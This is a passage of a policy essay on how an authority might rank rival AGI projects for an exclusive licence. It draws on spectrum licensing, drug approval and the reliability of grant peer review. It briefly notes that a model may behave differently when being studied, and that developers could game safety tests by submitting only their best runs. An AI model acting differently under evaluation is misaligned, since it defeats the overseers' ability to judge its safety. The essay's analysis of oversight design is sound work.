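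A scoring auction therefore brings back the problem of the hearings. The authority has to decide what counts as safety, send people to measure it and defend the result against the losers' lawyers. The one improvement is that the authority must state its trade-offs before it sees the applications, whereas the FCC never really explained how many hours of an owner's time were worth a year of experience. Officials would then find it harder to adjust the weights to suit a favourite. But a point of AGI safety has no market price, and if a catastrophe could kill a large part of humanity, almost any reasonable w would be so high that the fee hardly mattered and the safety scores decided the winner, as in a beauty contest.

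### What Wheeler takes from spectrum licensing

In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, responds to Sam Altman's call for a federal agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. Drawing on his FCC experience, Wheeler thinks spectrum licences ended up protecting the companies that held them. The licences kept competitors out, he says, and the holders used the wealth they gained to get politicians to weaken the public obligations attached to the licences. He expects AI licences to do the same for the largest developers.

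He also doubts that AI licensing would work, because AI models are not scarce the way frequencies are. People run pirate radio stations with cheap equipment, and he recalls closing one in a Brooklyn attic that used a laptop and a transmitter. Freely available models make "pirate AI" possible too. He would keep the safety standards in Altman's proposal and the agency to enforce them, and apply the standards to everyone who offers AI. His model is a threshold review, the technical approval required for any device that emits radio signals, including a talking Elmo doll.

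Wheeler was criticising ordinary licences, and his warning about enriching incumbents applies more strongly to an exclusive one. His point about pirates applies less to a scheme that covers only the most capable projects. People can modify an open model on a laptop, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is far easier to find than a transmitter in an attic. Open models are a more serious problem, since they trail the best closed ones by only months.

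The history of spectrum licensing is a better guide to how applicants behave than to how much the choice matters. If the FCC picked the wrong applicant for Selbyville, the town got a slightly worse radio station, and somebody better could buy it a year later. Kwerel and Strack rely on such resales to correct mistakes. A mistake about AGI may be impossible to correct. This makes a careful comparison more valuable than it was in broadcasting, and may justify spending far more on it than the FCC did. It also makes relying on the applicants' promises more dangerous.

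The Constitution protects broadcasters from government control of what they say, so the FCC often relied on indirect signs of good service, such as who would manage the station. An AGI authority could assess safety more directly by testing the models, reading the developers' incident records and trying to break into their systems. If these checks predict how a project will behave, the authority could do much better than the FCC. If they don't, it may also end up relying on indirect signs, such as the number of hours that safety staff promise to work.

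## Drug approval: a fixed standard, and the exceptions that compare

Drug regulators require experiments, whereas the FCC mostly judged broadcasters on their promises. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to test the drug on people and persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the results are good enough. This is a threshold review, meaning that the drug has to meet a fixed standard. A few rules do compare drugs, but only Norway made comparison a general condition of entering the market.

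### From the first trial to approval

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. The company may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 trials usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to see how much people can tolerate. Phase 2 trials, often with a few hundred patients, look for common side effects and signs that the drug works. Phase 3 trials can involve several thousand patients, and researchers normally assign them at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

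A drug company designs, pays for and runs its own trials, then sends the FDA a huge dossier of results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this "approval regulation" in *An FDA for AI?*, meaning that the regulator both requires tests and can veto the product based on the results. Each power strengthens the other. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they need its approval, and they test more than they would otherwise because the regulator is probably harder to satisfy than their own managers.

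To be approved, a drug must be effective, and its benefits must outweigh its risks. It generally doesn't have to beat the drugs already on sale. A company can often test its drug against a placebo, or show that it is not much worse than a standard treatment, so the tenth blood-pressure drug faces roughly the same test as the first.

Congress built up this standard after disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for AI, recounts how more than 100 Americans died in 1937 from a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze. The manufacturer had checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. Congress required evidence of safety the next year, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962.

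### Norway's need clause

Norway went further and required a new drug to be needed as well as medically justified, under a 1938 law that took effect in 1941. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019), a study of the government's archives, reports that the law never defined need. In practice, a drug had to do something existing drugs did not, or do the same job better or more cheaply. Officials usually allowed between two and seven brands of the same substance.

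The clause kept many drugs off the Norwegian market. *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?*, which draws on interviews with regulators and other experts, reports that Norway rejected about 40% of applications between 1981 and 1983. Need played a part in 60% of those rejections, or about a quarter of all applications. Norway had around 2,200 drugs on the market, while European countries outside the Nordic region had between 7,000 and 25,000.

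Officials were especially strict with cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics. They had approved three by 1971 and refused at least ten more by 1979. To win approval, a company had to show that in some situation doctors should prefer its drug to every other antibiotic on sale, and officials often thought that ordinary penicillin would do. They worried that heavy use of newer antibiotics would breed resistant bacteria, which also harm people who never took the drug. An antibiotic could therefore be safe and effective for the patient and still make everyone slightly worse off by being on the market, which is the closest that drug regulation comes to the argument for limiting the number of AGI projects.

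Because need had no definition, companies could not tailor their applications to it as broadcasters did with the FCC's formula for working owners. They also had little protection against a bad decision, since they could complain and ask the board to reconsider but could not appeal on the merits. Karl Evang, Norway's health director from 1938 to 1972, said there was little point in appeals because the board already contained the country's best experts. In one case the board found no need for a drug but offered to reconsider if the company cut its price. An AGI authority that had hired most of the available experts could defend itself as Evang did, and it would be just as hard to tell whether its decisions were right.

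Norway abolished the clause in 1994, when it joined the European single market. The number of drugs then grew gradually, although researchers had expected it to reach 3,000 or 4,000 within a few years. Regulators did approve more near-copies of existing drugs. Prices fell over the next decade, partly because of new price controls, and spending on drugs stayed low. Norwegians' use of antibiotics was still falling between 2000 and 2010. The clause may have had less effect than the small number of drugs suggested, or other controls may have had the same effect once it was gone. We can't tell which from one trend before and after a single change in the law.

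Doctors could also get round the clause by applying for a permit to use an unapproved drug for a particular patient. Officials rarely refused, and issued 16,000 permits in 1977. In some large hospitals, these drugs made up as much as a fifth of spending on medicines. Norway could be strict partly because other countries had approved the drugs it turned away. A country that closed four of its five AGI projects would have no similar fallback unless it was willing to rely on foreign projects.

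The comparison also favoured whoever came first, since a company had to justify a new drug against those already on sale. The main limit on this advantage was that every approval expired after five years, and a drug that was no longer needed could lose its approval. One of the experts interviewed thought this was the most important part of the system.

### Breaking an exclusive right

In the United States, approval of a drug for a rare disease can depend on how it compares with a rival. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gives the first company to win approval for such a drug seven years of exclusivity. During that time, the FDA may not approve another company's version of the same drug for the same disease unless it is clinically superior. A version is clinically superior if it is more effective, is safer for a substantial share of patients or, in unusual cases, makes some other major contribution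 to their care.

The best-known contest was over interferon, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. Biogen's version, Avonex, had exclusivity until 2003. Its rival Serono ran a trial in which 677 patients took either Avonex or Serono's version, Rebif. After 24 weeks, 75% of the patients on Rebif had not had a relapse, compared with 63% on Avonex. The FDA let Rebif on to the market in 2002, about a year before Avonex's exclusivity was due to end, although more patients on Rebif had reactions at the injection site. Superiority on one measure was enough, so the FDA did not have to weigh fewer relapses against more injection-site reactions.

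This is an attractive way to keep the holder of an exclusive right under pressure, because a better rival can end its protection at any time. The FDA may also approve a rival if the holder can't make enough of the drug. But Serono could develop and test Rebif during those seven years because exclusivity only stopped it from selling the drug. AGI developers that lost the review couldn't do the same if the licence barred them from training new models.

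### Paying for what is better

Most comparisons between drugs happen after approval, when someone has to pay for the drugs. Since 2011, a company launching a new drug in Germany has had to submit evidence on how the drug compares with the standard treatment. A committee of doctors, hospitals and health insurers then decides how much benefit the drug adds, on a scale from major added benefit to less benefit than the standard treatment. The company can set its own price for the first six months. After that, the price depends on negotiations with the insurers, who usually pay little or no extra for a drug with no proven advantage.

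Germany's institute for assessing medical evidence, IQWiG, reviewed 216 drugs that entered the market between 2011 and 2017. It found a major or considerable added benefit for 25% and a minor or unquantifiable one for 16%. For 58%, the evidence did not show any added benefit. Nearly all the drugs had passed the European Union's test of quality, safety and efficacy, so passing it gave doctors very little help in choosing among them.

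A drug with "no proven benefit" over an older one may still be better, because it takes much more evidence to compare two good drugs than to show that one of them works. Suppose 40% of patients recover on a placebo, 60% on an old drug and 65% on a new one. A trial of the new drug against the placebo needs about 120 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A trial against the old drug needs about 2,900, because the difference is a fifth as large, and detecting a difference a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many patients.

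AGI reviewers would have the same difficulty. They could perhaps tell a careful developer from a reckless one with a modest amount of testing, but choosing a single winner would usually mean comparing the best two, which are likely to be close in safety. A German committee that can't tell two drugs apart can leave both on sale and hold down the price of the newer one, but an authority with only one AGI licence to grant would still have to choose between the developers.

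Since January 2025 the European Union has also compared drugs jointly, starting with new cancer drugs and gene and cell therapies. Drugs for rare diseases will follow in 2028 and all other new drugs in 2030. Experts from the member states report how well a drug works compared with the alternatives and how certain the evidence is, but they are not allowed to conclude whether the drug is better overall. Each country has to consider the report but makes its own decisions about value and payment. The scheme has had little time to show results, because a drug's report comes out only after its approval. The division of work still makes sense, because countries can agree on what a trial found even if they use different standard treatments or disagree about how much a few extra months of life are worth. An international AGI body could publish a shared assessment of each project in the same way, but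 member states that wanted only one project would still have to agree on how to weigh the findings.

### The commissioner's vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA began to choose some companies for much faster review. The commissioner's national priority vouchers promised a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a drug could qualify by serving any one of five national priorities:

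- responding to a public health crisis
- offering an innovative, breakthrough therapy
- meeting a large unmet medical need
- moving drug development or manufacturing to the United States
- making treatment more affordable.

The FDA gave no weights for these, and they have little in common. The first nine recipients, named in October 2025, included a gene therapy for deafness, a pancreatic cancer drug, a fertility treatment expected to cost less than an expensive rival, and an old anaesthetic that its maker would produce domestically. Later vouchers went to two obesity drugs, a cholesterol pill and, in April 2026, three psychedelic or related treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress.

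David Ridley, an economist who helped design an earlier kind of voucher that companies can sell, welcomed the programme but pointed out that it "requires the government to pick winners", according to BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security*. Critics soon objected to how the government picked them. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) reports that companies could apply with a 350-word statement, and that some received offers without applying. When the White House announced that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk would cut the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for both companies in time for the president's news conference. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reported that Congressman Frank Pallone and Senator Bernie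 Sanders had warned of a "lucrative gift" for companies the president favoured. The signatories of a letter published by CSPI (2026), a consumer group, objected that some of the priorities were outside the FDA's remit.

The reviews themselves also raised doubts. Perrone's sources said that Lilly wanted the FDA to check its application for completeness in one week, although staff normally take up to 60 days. The company and the agency settled on two weeks. One person involved said that important chemical data seemed to be missing and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the rules if the science was sound. Two senior officials declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted its legality. Congress had authorised the FDA's other fast-track schemes, but not this one.

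The FDA replied that drugs with vouchers had to meet the same legal standards as any others. It said that its scientists made independent recommendations, a council of senior officials discussed them, and the usual division of the agency made the final decision. But Perrone's sources said in January 2026 that the senior officials voted and the staff reviewers did not. The commissioner, Marty Makary, defended the programme as an experiment the agency needed to try. The programme produced some quick and apparently good decisions. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* cites a combination treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that had cut the risk of death by 54% in a Phase 3 trial.

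Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that in July even industry groups wanted more openness about how the programme worked. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 12 November that the agency has shelved it. The health department disputes this, saying the pilot continues while the FDA considers feedback. Of the 22 drugs that received vouchers, 12 have won approval, several of them at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine that remain.

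A company that didn't get a voucher lost only some time, since it could still apply for an ordinary review. Even so, vouchers were valuable enough that price cuts and voucher awards repeatedly coincided, and one recipient pressed reviewers to hurry. A sole AGI licence would be worth much more, and a list of broad national priorities would let officials justify awarding it to almost anyone. A law that set narrow safety criteria and required published reasons would make this harder. It would also give the scheme a better chance of outlasting the official who started it.

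### How regulators learn what companies know

A drug company knows more about its product than the FDA does, but the gap is much smaller than it would be if the FDA read only what companies chose to publish. Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues showed this in 2008 with 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA had judged 38 of them (51%) positive, but 94% seemed positive to someone reading the medical journals, because companies had left many of the failures unpublished or presented them as successes.

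The FDA could see the failures because a company has to register a drug with the agency before testing it on people. Companies also state in advance what a trial will measure, so they can't easily pick a flattering result afterward and call it the goal. The table lists the main methods and what an AI developer could offer in their place.

| What drug companies provide | What it makes harder | What AI developers could provide |
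|---|---|---|
| The goals and analysis plan of each trial, fixed in advance | Picking the best-looking result afterwards | A list of tests and pass marks, filed before the tests begin |
| Data on individual patients | Hiding problems in a summary | Full records of every test, including abandoned ones |
| Access for inspectors to trial sites and factories | Inventing or losing records | Access to staff, models, training logs and security systems |
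| Reports of side effects, and further studies after approval | Ignoring harms too rare to appear in trials | Reports of incidents and near misses, and monitoring of use |

AI developers could supply most of this now, and some already give outside evaluators part of it. The first two would take little effort and would make the review harder to game. A developer that had to file its test plan could not run twenty versions of a test and submit only the best one, at least if inspectors could check its computer logs for unreported runs.

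Follow-up after approval is the weakest part of the drug system. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 31% of those commitments. Once a company has approval, it has less reason to spend money looking for problems, and regulators are reluctant to withdraw a drug that patients rely on. An AGI authority could avoid this by granting permission in stages and withholding the next stage until the developer had finished the studies it had promised.

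Even with full records, a reviewer of AI projects would learn less than the FDA does. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate is probably below about one in 1,000. A developer can easily run its model 3,000 times, but the same calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it is being studied.

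### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet. One is that regulators need a clearly defined product to approve. A molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new model. Another is that a drug that fails review is harmless if it is never sold, whereas a thief can use a stolen AI model that never went on sale.

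Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can measure how often it happens and how severe it is. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can list all the serious dangers of AI, let alone estimate their probabilities. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices because their designers had not imagined one.

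Their third concern is enforcement. A new medicine is difficult to sell secretly because doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to pay for it. AI developers could keep new models to themselves or move abroad, and few officials are watching them, whereas the United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Carpenter and Ezell see some hope in the enormous amount of computing that frontier training requires, which regulators may be able to detect.

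They conclude that the conditions for an effective system may not exist yet, but that governments could create them by starting with lighter rules and learning from the results. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. They acknowledge that starting with lighter rules is risky because a country may not get a second chance after the worst kind of AI accident.

Comparative review would help with some of these difficulties and make others worse. Closing projects can reduce the danger even if nobody can measure it. But the authority needs a common scale to rank the projects, and the lack of one is Carpenter and Ezell's main concern. An exclusive licence would also weaken one of the FDA's advantages. Drug companies behave well with the regulator partly because they will be back with another drug. A developer that expects a single, decisive contest has less reason to protect its reputation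 for honesty, and may have no reason to once it has lost.

### The case in Certified Safe

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. It points out that frontier models are so expensive to make that there are few to review, and that developers all build them in roughly the same stages. Its scheme borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a large computing threshold. During supervised training, the developer and the regulator would list requirements and plan experiments to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would state how the developer could use it and what monitoring had to continue.

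This deals with several of Carpenter and Ezell's objections, because review starts early enough to protect models from theft and officials watch the training instead of waiting for a dossier. The two papers are closer on measurement than they first appear. The main challenges listed in *Certified Safe* include writing a complete set of requirements and designing experiments that reliably test them, and the paper calls for urgent work on both. It also raises concerns about developers that use a model internally without approval, and about a computing threshold that could cover harmless models.

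The paper's best evidence is aviation's safety record. Two people died in American commercial flying between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the plane in 2017 without fully understanding a new flight-control system, in part because Boeing employees had misled it. Aviation regulators had decades of experience, clear standards and access to the factory, but they still missed something important that the manufacturer knew.

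The scheme is a threshold review, and it would need changes before anyone could use it to rank projects. Each developer would work out its own plan of experiments with the regulator. That is sensible when models differ, but the authority would then be comparing projects that had taken different tests. It could set a common core of tests, add others for each model, and rank only on the core. Developers would then have a strong reason to neglect whatever was outside the core.

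### Why comparison stayed with payment

Comparison kept some unneeded antibiotics out of Norway, got Rebif to American patients a year early, and showed German insurers which new drugs justified a higher price. Despite these benefits, European law has long based market approval only on quality, safety and efficacy. The European Community considered a need clause in 1963 and dropped it under heavy pressure from industry. In Norway, decisions about need largely moved to the lists of drugs that hospitals stock and the public insurer pays for.

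Industry pressure only partly explains why regulators don't generally require a new drug to be better than existing ones. A second drug for the same disease is often useful even if it is worse on average, because some patients can't tolerate the first, or the first may run short. Companies rarely have good head-to-head evidence at launch, and requiring it would delay treatments that work. A regulator deciding whether a drug can be sold must say yes or no, whereas a payer can pay 10% more for a slightly better drug and revise the price when new evidence arrives.

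Some of this applies to AGI too. A second project would provide a fallback, and evidence about which project is safer will be thin at first. The main difference is who bears the risk. Most drugs, such as blood-pressure pills, can harm only the people who take them, so approving another does little damage to anyone else. AGI projects, like Norway's antibiotics, could also harm people who never use them.

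Governments could still copy the German arrangement by allowing every project that met a fixed standard to continue and giving the safer ones better terms, such as larger public contracts or earlier access to new chips. A mistaken ranking would then cost a developer money instead of shutting it down. But every project that met the standard would keep running, and in the earlier worked example most of the danger came from the number of projects.

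## Research funding: how reliably experts rank rival proposals

Research funders receive more sound proposals than they can pay for, so they have to compare proposals themselves, whereas drug regulators mostly leave comparison to others. Funders ask experts to score the proposals, then fund those with the best scores. Researchers have been checking these scores since the 1970s. Their results help estimate ρ, the score validity in the earlier worked example, for a review of AGI projects.

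### From scores to a cut-off

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, sends each application to a panel of scientists in the field. Two or three of them read it closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel uses these first scores to set aside roughly the weaker half of the applications. It discusses the rest, and every member then gives each of those a final score. The NIH averages an application's final scores and converts the average to a percentile, which ranks it among the applications the panel has reviewed. If an application is at the 12th percentile, about 12% scored better.

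Each institute within the NIH funds applications mostly in order of their peer review scores until its money runs out. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reports that the cut-off is seldom beyond the 20th percentile and has been near the 10th at some institutes. Officials can depart from the order, and 13% of the main NIH research grants awarded between 2003 and 2007 had scores worse than the cut-off.

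### How often reviewers agree

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published an experiment with 150 proposals in chemistry, economics and physics, half of which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded. The researchers had new reviewers score all 150 and compared the new ranking with the old one. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. If the two rankings had been unrelated, about half the proposals would have switched halves. The researchers concluded that roughly half of a proposal's fate depended on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

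Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought the result had been overdramatised. The old and new average scores had correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 in the three fields, which would by themselves put a little over a quarter of the proposals in opposite halves of the two rankings. Harnad also pointed out that NSF officials read the reviewers' comments as well as their scores, and that more reviewers would have brought the two rankings closer. These objections are fair, but an applicant for a sole licence would care more about whether a second panel would have picked somebody else than about the correlation.

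Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found similar results in the largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which drew on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications instead of differences between reviewers. It is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if their scores are unrelated. Reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review, depending on the funder, and between 0.50 and 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviews that an application usually got.

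If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Reliability also limits validity. If reviewers' errors are independent and average to zero, ρ is the square root of R. The table applies this formula to the earlier example of five AGI projects, assuming a single review has a reliability of 0.25.

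| Reviewers per project | Reliability of the average score | ρ | Risk of catastrophe from the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.1% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 2.7% |

The first few reviewers bring most of the benefit. The table also overstates ρ, because reviewers who read the same documents can make the same mistake, and averaging doesn't remove it. If half of the agreement between reviewers came from shared mistakes, four reviewers would give a ρ of 0.53 instead of 0.76, and no number of reviewers could raise it above 0.71. AGI reviewers would be especially likely to share mistakes if they all relied on tests the developer had run.

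Better reviewers may not solve the problem either. In the Norwegian data, stable habits such as harshness accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so training harsh reviewers to be more lenient would change little. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did, perhaps because they noticed more points to dispute. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less.

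### Why the best proposals are the hardest to rank

In Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 43 experienced reviewers scored 25 NIH applications under realistic conditions. The researchers found no agreement between reviewers who scored the same application. Slides from the project, published by the NIH (2017), give agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05. The members of each panel had persuaded one another without getting closer to what another panel would decide. A unanimous verdict from one AGI review panel would therefore be weaker evidence than it seemed.

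However, these were all good applications. The NIH had funded every one of them, some at once and the others after revision, as Hamilton (2018) explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Reviews are less reliable when proposals are closer in quality, a problem known as range restriction. Suppose that the quality of all proposals has a variance of 1 and that a reviewer's errors have a variance of 2. The reliability of one review is then 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. Among the best fifth of proposals, quality has a variance of only about 0.22, so reliability falls to 0.22/2.22, or 0.10, even though the reviewers are just as accurate.

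In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee studied 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. A single review had a reliability of 0.37 across the whole set, but estimates for the best applications alone were low and sometimes zero. They advise against judging peer review by such subsets. They also note that the reviewers used a scale meant for both good and bad proposals, and might separate the best ones more successfully in a second round devoted to that.

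Peer review is not arbitrary, but it is of little help to a funder that can pay for only one proposal in ten and has to choose among the good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding about 81% of the time for the poorer applications, but only about 34% of the time for the top ones. The top applications were close to the cut-off, where a small difference in score changes the decision.

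### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether review scores predicted later results for 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year and adjusted for each applicant's record and institution. Grants with percentile scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications on average. The scores predicted differences in results best among the most highly rated grants.

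Fang and colleagues reanalysed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, since the NIH now rarely funds proposals with worse scores. Within this group, the review score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Even among grants with the best possible percentile, 17% produced no citations.

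These findings are compatible because citations vary so much between grants. The typical grant got 116 citations, but the average was 291 because a few got thousands, so a real difference in averages is a poor guide to any one grant. Fang and colleagues suspected that part of this weak relationship was spurious, because citations became more common in the same years that the cut-off tightened. Li and Agha compared grants within years, which largely addresses that concern. For a funder awarding thousands of grants, a 15% improvement is well worth having. An AGI authority making a single choice would get a similarly small average improvement, and the result would still depend mostly on luck.

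Both analyses cover only funded grants, because rejected projects usually never happen and so have no results. This range restriction makes the scores look less useful than they are. If scores and results both follow a bell curve, the usual correction raises the correlation from about 0.09 among the top fifth to about 0.19 among all applicants. The true ρ could be higher, because citations are a crude measure of good research. If ρ were only 0.2 for AGI projects, the top scorer in the worked example would carry a risk of 5.4%, compared with 6.4% for a project picked at random.

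*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, a review by Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), cites evidence that the best rejected applicants go on to do as well as the winners, measured by citations. It also cites an earlier review that found panels may be able to separate flawed proposals from good ones but have more difficulty telling the best proposals apart.

### Known names and new ideas

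Reviewers may favour applicants they have heard of. Li and Agha tested for this, and their result held after they accounted for applicants' past papers, grants and universities, so reputation did not fully explain the scores. However, Schweiger and colleagues cite studies in which applicants who also served as reviewers did better than rivals with stronger publication records.

They also describe a study of the European Research Council in which applicants with a history of risky research were at a disadvantage. Most of the bias came at the first stage, when panel members had only a short description and a CV. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a related problem: a panel will reasonably prefer a project that already has data and early results, so a subject that nobody has studied tends to stay unstudied.

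An AGI authority has good reason to be somewhat conservative about untried plans for controlling a powerful system, but familiar methods may be inadequate too. A developer with a well-known safety team and extensive results from standard tests could beat one whose new method dealt with a danger the tests didn't cover. The authority could reduce this bias by having some reviewers assess the evidence without knowing which company supplied it, though experts would probably recognise the leading models.

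### The cost of losing and the flood of applications

Schweiger and colleagues report that a proposal takes 25 to 50 days to write. At success rates of 10 to 25%, researchers spend 100 to 500 days writing proposals for each project funded. An Australian study found that applicants bore 85% of the total cost of competition. In one private computer science competition, 1,090 applicants sought two awards worth $120,000 in total. If each application had cost $110, the applicants' combined costs would have roughly equaled the prize money.

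For AGI projects, the paperwork would cost little compared with a training run, but it would take up safety researchers' time, which is scarcer than money. If the best safety researchers at five companies spent half a year on applications, they would do half a year less work on the systems themselves, except where preparing the application led them to find and fix faults.

AI has made applications much easier to write. The ERC received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807 the year before, and expects to fund about 4.8% of them, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). It is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI, because the ERC also opened the competition to people up to ten years past their doctorate instead of seven, as Think Ordo! (2026) notes in *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus*. Tighter budgets have added to the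 pressure in Britain, according to Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026).

Funders have begun to limit the number of applications. Since September 2025 the NIH has accepted no more than six a year from any lead researcher. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced eight measures in September 2026. It will work with universities to keep down the number of applications to popular schemes, let its staff reject some at the start, and interview applicants for riskier awards. It will also have applicants review one another's proposals more often.

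Using AI to reject applications has gone badly so far. An AI system turned down half the applications to a UKRI-funded cybersecurity competition before anyone had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After a backlash, the organisers agreed to reassess every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026). *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared AI scores with human ones for 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores correlated with an individual reviewer's at 0.19 on average, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Their correlation with a panel member's scores was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two members. The study tested small models from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

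An AGI authority would have few applicants, but each could use AI to produce thousands of pages of polished argument. Good documentation used to be some evidence of a careful organisation, because careful people had to spend a long time writing it. It is now much weaker evidence, and the authority would learn more from questioning the engineers and testing the models.

### Partial lotteries

When reviewers can't tell which proposals are best, many of the winners are selected by luck. *Assessing quality of selection procedures (2022)* estimates that 75% of the selected proposals should not have been selected when there are two reviewers, low agreement between them and room for only 5% of the proposals. The figure falls to 18% with more than four reviewers, better agreement and room for half of the proposals.

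Some funders have responded with a partial lottery. A panel rejects the weak applications, may choose a few outstanding ones, and draws lots among those it can't tell apart in quality. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the top 20% of applications and pick at random which of those to fund. Hamilton reports that Pier's team proposed something similar.

New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first large public funder to award grants by lottery, using it for small grants meant for unconventional ideas. In a survey published in 2020, 63% of the 126 applicants who replied accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40% wanted one for other kinds. Most had spent as long on their applications as they would have without the lottery, so it did little to reduce the time lost on unsuccessful applications. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only between applications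 at the cut-off. The British Academy has used a partial lottery for small humanities and social science grants since 2022, and reported that its awards reached a wider range of researchers. These results are encouraging on fairness, but they don't show whether lotteries lead to better or worse research. Finding out would take many grants and several years.

In the AGI example with ρ at 0.5, drawing lots between the two top scorers would give a risk of 4.6%, slightly higher than the 4.1% from choosing the top scorer but much lower than the 6.4% from drawing lots among all five. In exchange, developers would gain less from gaming the last few points, and officials couldn't steer the licence to the finalist they favoured. This looks reasonable if the authority suspects that the top scores owe much to gaming. It would be harder to defend in public, since many people would be alarmed that a coin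 toss had decided who built AGI.

### What carries over to AGI projects

Telling a reckless AGI developer from a careful one should be easier than choosing between the best two, as the drug trials suggested. In the worked example, with four reviewers per project and ρ at 0.76, the safer project gets the higher score 95% of the time if its rival is four times as dangerous. That falls to 79% if the rival is twice as dangerous, and to 58%, little better than chance, if it is only a fifth more dangerous. Mistakes between similar projects also do less harm. Most of a review's value would therefore come from keeping out reckless developers, and a good minimum standard could do much of that without a ranking.

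The authority would have some advantages over a research funder. A grant reviewer has to predict results from a written plan, often while reading several others. With five applicants, AGI reviewers could spend months on each one, test its existing models themselves and ask follow-up questions. This should make each reviewer's judgement more reliable, which longer applications or a larger panel would not do.

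The authority could also afford to have two separate panels review every project. Hesselberg and colleagues call this the most direct way to measure a panel's reliability, though usually too expensive for funders. With only five projects, the correlation between the panels would be nearly meaningless. If it were 0.6, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.97. But if the panels chose different winners, the authority would at least know that the choice was close, and could investigate further before shutting down any project.

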